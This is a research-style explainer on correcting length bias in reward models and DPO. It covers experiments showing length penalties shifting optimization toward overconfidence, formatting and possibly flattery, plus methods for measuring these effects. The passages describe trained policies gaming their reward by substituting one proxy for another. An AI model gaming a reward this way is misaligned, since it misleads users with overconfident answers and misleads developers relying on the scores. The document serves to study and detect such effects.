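To look for substitution during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was an explicit reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of λ, then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions with free-form answers (TriviaQA). The models also output a probability that each trivia answer was correct. Ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

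| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

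At λ = 8, the policy answered fewer trivia questions correctly, stated slightly higher confidence, and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

The strength of the penalty explains much of this result. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 removed them. At that strength, the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in confidence were both within the uncertainty. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a penalty pushes answers well below their original length, but not whether removing only the length added by training does the same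 harm.

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with about four fifths of that growth coming from falling accuracy and the rest from rising confidence. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimization moving from length to confidence, but they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They also did not count refusals, which would lower trivia accuracy too.

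Their interpretation is still plausible, because cutting phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" both shortens an answer and tends to raise its reward. *One Bias After Another* tested this on the same five reward models. All of them scored wrong answers higher without such a phrase in front than with one. When the correct answer contained the phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average.

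The same study found that attempts to remove length bias can reverse it. The researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one of ordinary length. DeBERTa did so more often when the correct solution was expanded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, did so less often, although the expanded solutions were still correct.

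### How far the theory covers implicit rewards

Lamparth and colleagues used explicit reward models in all their experiments, but they extend the theory to DPO in an appendix. A DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so the implicit reward can replace the explicit score in the proofs.

The impossibility proof also applies to corrections to a finished implicit reward, such as the fitted length trends described earlier. It holds for test results, such as ranking accuracy, that don't change when every answer to a prompt gains the same amount of reward.

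R-DPO and SamPO instead change the training loss, so they produce a new policy with a new implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect fixed test sets to be insufficient for these methods too, but don't prove it. SimPO trains without a reference model, so its log-ratio against any model may also become extreme. Comparing the answers of two trained policies works for all of these methods because it doesn't depend on the training method.

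### Formatting after a length correction

*BA-DPO* contains the closest test of substitution with implicit rewards. It measured formatting on the same MultiPref judgments it used for length. When only one of two answers contained Markdown, the code for headings, lists and bold text, annotators preferred the formatted answer about 73 percent of the time, the same rate at which they preferred much longer answers.

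DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers but raised the share with Markdown only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between runs. The held-out gap, now between pairs that differ in formatting and pairs that don't, was still 0.066, so the implicit reward had learned a formatting preference that barely showed in the policy's answers. BA-DPO reduced the gap to 0.004 when its bias parameter was set to track formatting. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it halved the gap, from 0.067 to 0.033.

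After length correction, the formatting preference remained under SamPO (a gap of 0.053) and reversed under R-DPO with α = 0.005 (−0.039). At R-DPO's published strength (α = 0.02), which had cut answers to 138 tokens, the share of answers containing Markdown rose to 70 percent. The paper concludes that the pressure on length had moved to formatting.

This suggests substitution, but again only under a penalty strong enough to make length collapse. With α = 0.005, the Markdown share was 63 percent, hardly different from DPO's. The 70 percent figure is also uncertain because the paper weights each policy's answers to match the reference model's length distribution. This policy's answers average 138 tokens and the reference model's about 289, so few are long enough to represent the upper part of that distribution.

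An experiment with simulated annotators gives a clearer view of what happens to a bias that nobody corrects. The researchers signed answers with first names associated with a gender and a race, and generated votes that favored women's names and names common among Black Americans. The reference model used each group of names about equally often. The table gives the probability that the small model signs with a name from each favored group:

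| Training | Woman's name | Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, correcting both | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BA-DPO, correcting gender only | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Correcting only for gender left the racial preference in place and removed 28 percent of the gender preference, compared with 89 percent when the method corrected for both. Many names indicate both race and gender, so a policy that still favors Black women's names because of race also keeps favoring women's names. The racial preference didn't grow, but it was already at 0.99 under DPO and had almost no room to. The result is better evidence that an uncorrected bias can undo a correction than that a bias moves, although the paper describes it as the same substitution pattern.

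### Why votes cannot determine the right length

A correction also needs a target, and preference votes alone can't supply one. *BA-DPO* proves this for any property on which annotators might be biased. Its model assumes that when only one of two answers is long, the log-odds of an annotator choosing it are

reward of the long answer − reward of the short answer + the annotator's bias toward long answers

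Suppose two answers are otherwise equal, and the log-odds are 1.0 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. Three explanations fit their votes equally well:

| Real value of the extra length | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |

If we add any amount to the reward of every long answer and subtract the same amount from every annotator's bias, the predicted votes don't change. So we can tell from the votes that Ana favors length by 0.4 more than Ben, but not how much of their shared preference is justified, even with more votes of the same kind. To compare all the annotators with each other, the theorem also requires a chain of shared comparisons that links them, each between an answer that has the property and one that doesn't.

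With β = 0.1, choosing to treat 0.6 of the shared preference as real quality multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing the long version by e⁶, or about 400.

By default, BA-DPO treats the shared preference as bias and is meant to keep the reference model's rate, but it removed only about half of the length DPO added. A developer can also set a target. An equal split is an obvious target for the names, and an extra round of training brought the DPO policy's probabilities from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47. The paper argues that length has no such fair value, so the reference model's length is the only sensible target. But that length results from earlier training choices, and it may be too short for some questions and too long for others. The paper suggests that judgments from people known to be unbiased could be used to set the level, but leaves this to future work.

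### When longer answers are better

One reason to keep some length preference is that longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and others that tested two corrections meant to remove length from the reward. Both corrections made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences, and they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. Zhengyu Hu and others likewise found that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information.

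Other evidence suggests that the benefit is limited. In Zhao and colleagues' results, reward begins to flatten with length at roughly 100 tokens. Mahmoud and others trained a policy on a fixed list of criteria, which led it to write longer answers. Independent judges rated the answers about one point higher on a seven-point scale for completeness than before training, but lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. This was a single training run, so it shows that completeness can rise while these other ratings fall, but not how often that happens.

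The right length also depends on the prompt, which a fixed penalty per token can't account for. Bu and others proposed a reward model that learns how much weight to give length for each prompt. In their test, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers 37 percent of the time and the ordinary policy's 28 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. The resulting policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261.

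A developer can separate the two parts of length by editing answers. In the kettle example, readers could compare answer B with a version that lacks only the friendly opening and with one that lacks only the soaking time. If the score falls by the same amount for each cut but readers miss only the soaking time, the score rewards length itself.

### What a length-controlled win rate measures

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections rely on length-controlled win rates. Dubois and others introduced the method for AlpacaEval in 2024. A language model judges the tested model's answers against a baseline's, and a logistic regression then predicts its verdicts:

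log-odds of a win = a + b · tanh(d / s) + a term for the prompt's difficulty

Here a is the tested model's general advantage, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so extreme differences have a limited effect. After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all prompts.

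Suppose a = −0.2 and b = 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Ignoring difficulty, the log-odds of winning are −0.2 + 0.8 · 0.76 = 0.41, which is a 60 percent chance. Removing the length term lowers the chance to 45 percent, which reverses the predicted winner.

Like the regressions on reward, the adjustment removes credit for useful content that comes with length. It also works poorly when one model's answers are longer by several standard deviations on every prompt, because tanh is always close to 1 and the regression can't separate b from a. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and others in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent when only the requested length changed, and that six-point range is larger than several of the differences between methods in the earlier sections.

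A judge that favors length can't determine whether a longer answer is better. The raw win rate counts all of the judge's preference for length as quality, while the length-controlled rate counts none of it. The win rate based on quality alone may lie anywhere between the two, or outside that range if the judge has other biases. Human judges have the same problem, since they also tend to choose longer answers. Checking answers against known facts or tests provides evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's preference for length.

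### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with precautions that follow from the experiments above.

1. **Choose the target and the other properties in advance.** For a length correction, track at least stated confidence, hedging, formatting, refusals and agreement with the user's opinions. In an analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies endorsing the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore favor flattery, although their training experiment found no clear increase.
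2. **Train at several strengths.** Include zero, a strength that brings length back to its starting level, and values on either side of it. Use several random seeds per strength and, if possible, a second reference model. When the score only ranks finished answers, apply each strength to the same set of candidates instead.
3. **Keep the scale of the reward constant.** A correction that halves the spread of the rewards makes the policy behave as if β had doubled, although rankings stay the same. For corrections applied to a finished reward, rescale the corrected rewards to their original standard deviation.
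4. **Sample new answers from every policy.** Use held-out prompts, with several answers per prompt, and include the model from before preference training. Repeat the regression of reward on length within prompts.
5. **Measure every property on these answers.** Compare formatting and hedging among answers of similar length, and check that each length range contains enough answers.
6. **Measure correctness separately.** Include questions that the model answers in its own words, since multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. Detecting a fall from 56 to 52 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 2,400 independent questions per policy, and more if results vary between training runs.
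7. **Plot correctness and each property against the strength of the correction.** If correctness rises at low strengths and falls at high ones, use a weaker correction. If it falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing useful content. If another property changes while length approaches its target, correct for both properties together and repeat the test.

A clean result applies only to the properties the developer measured, so it helps to have someone read a random sample of answers from before and after the correction and look for other changes.
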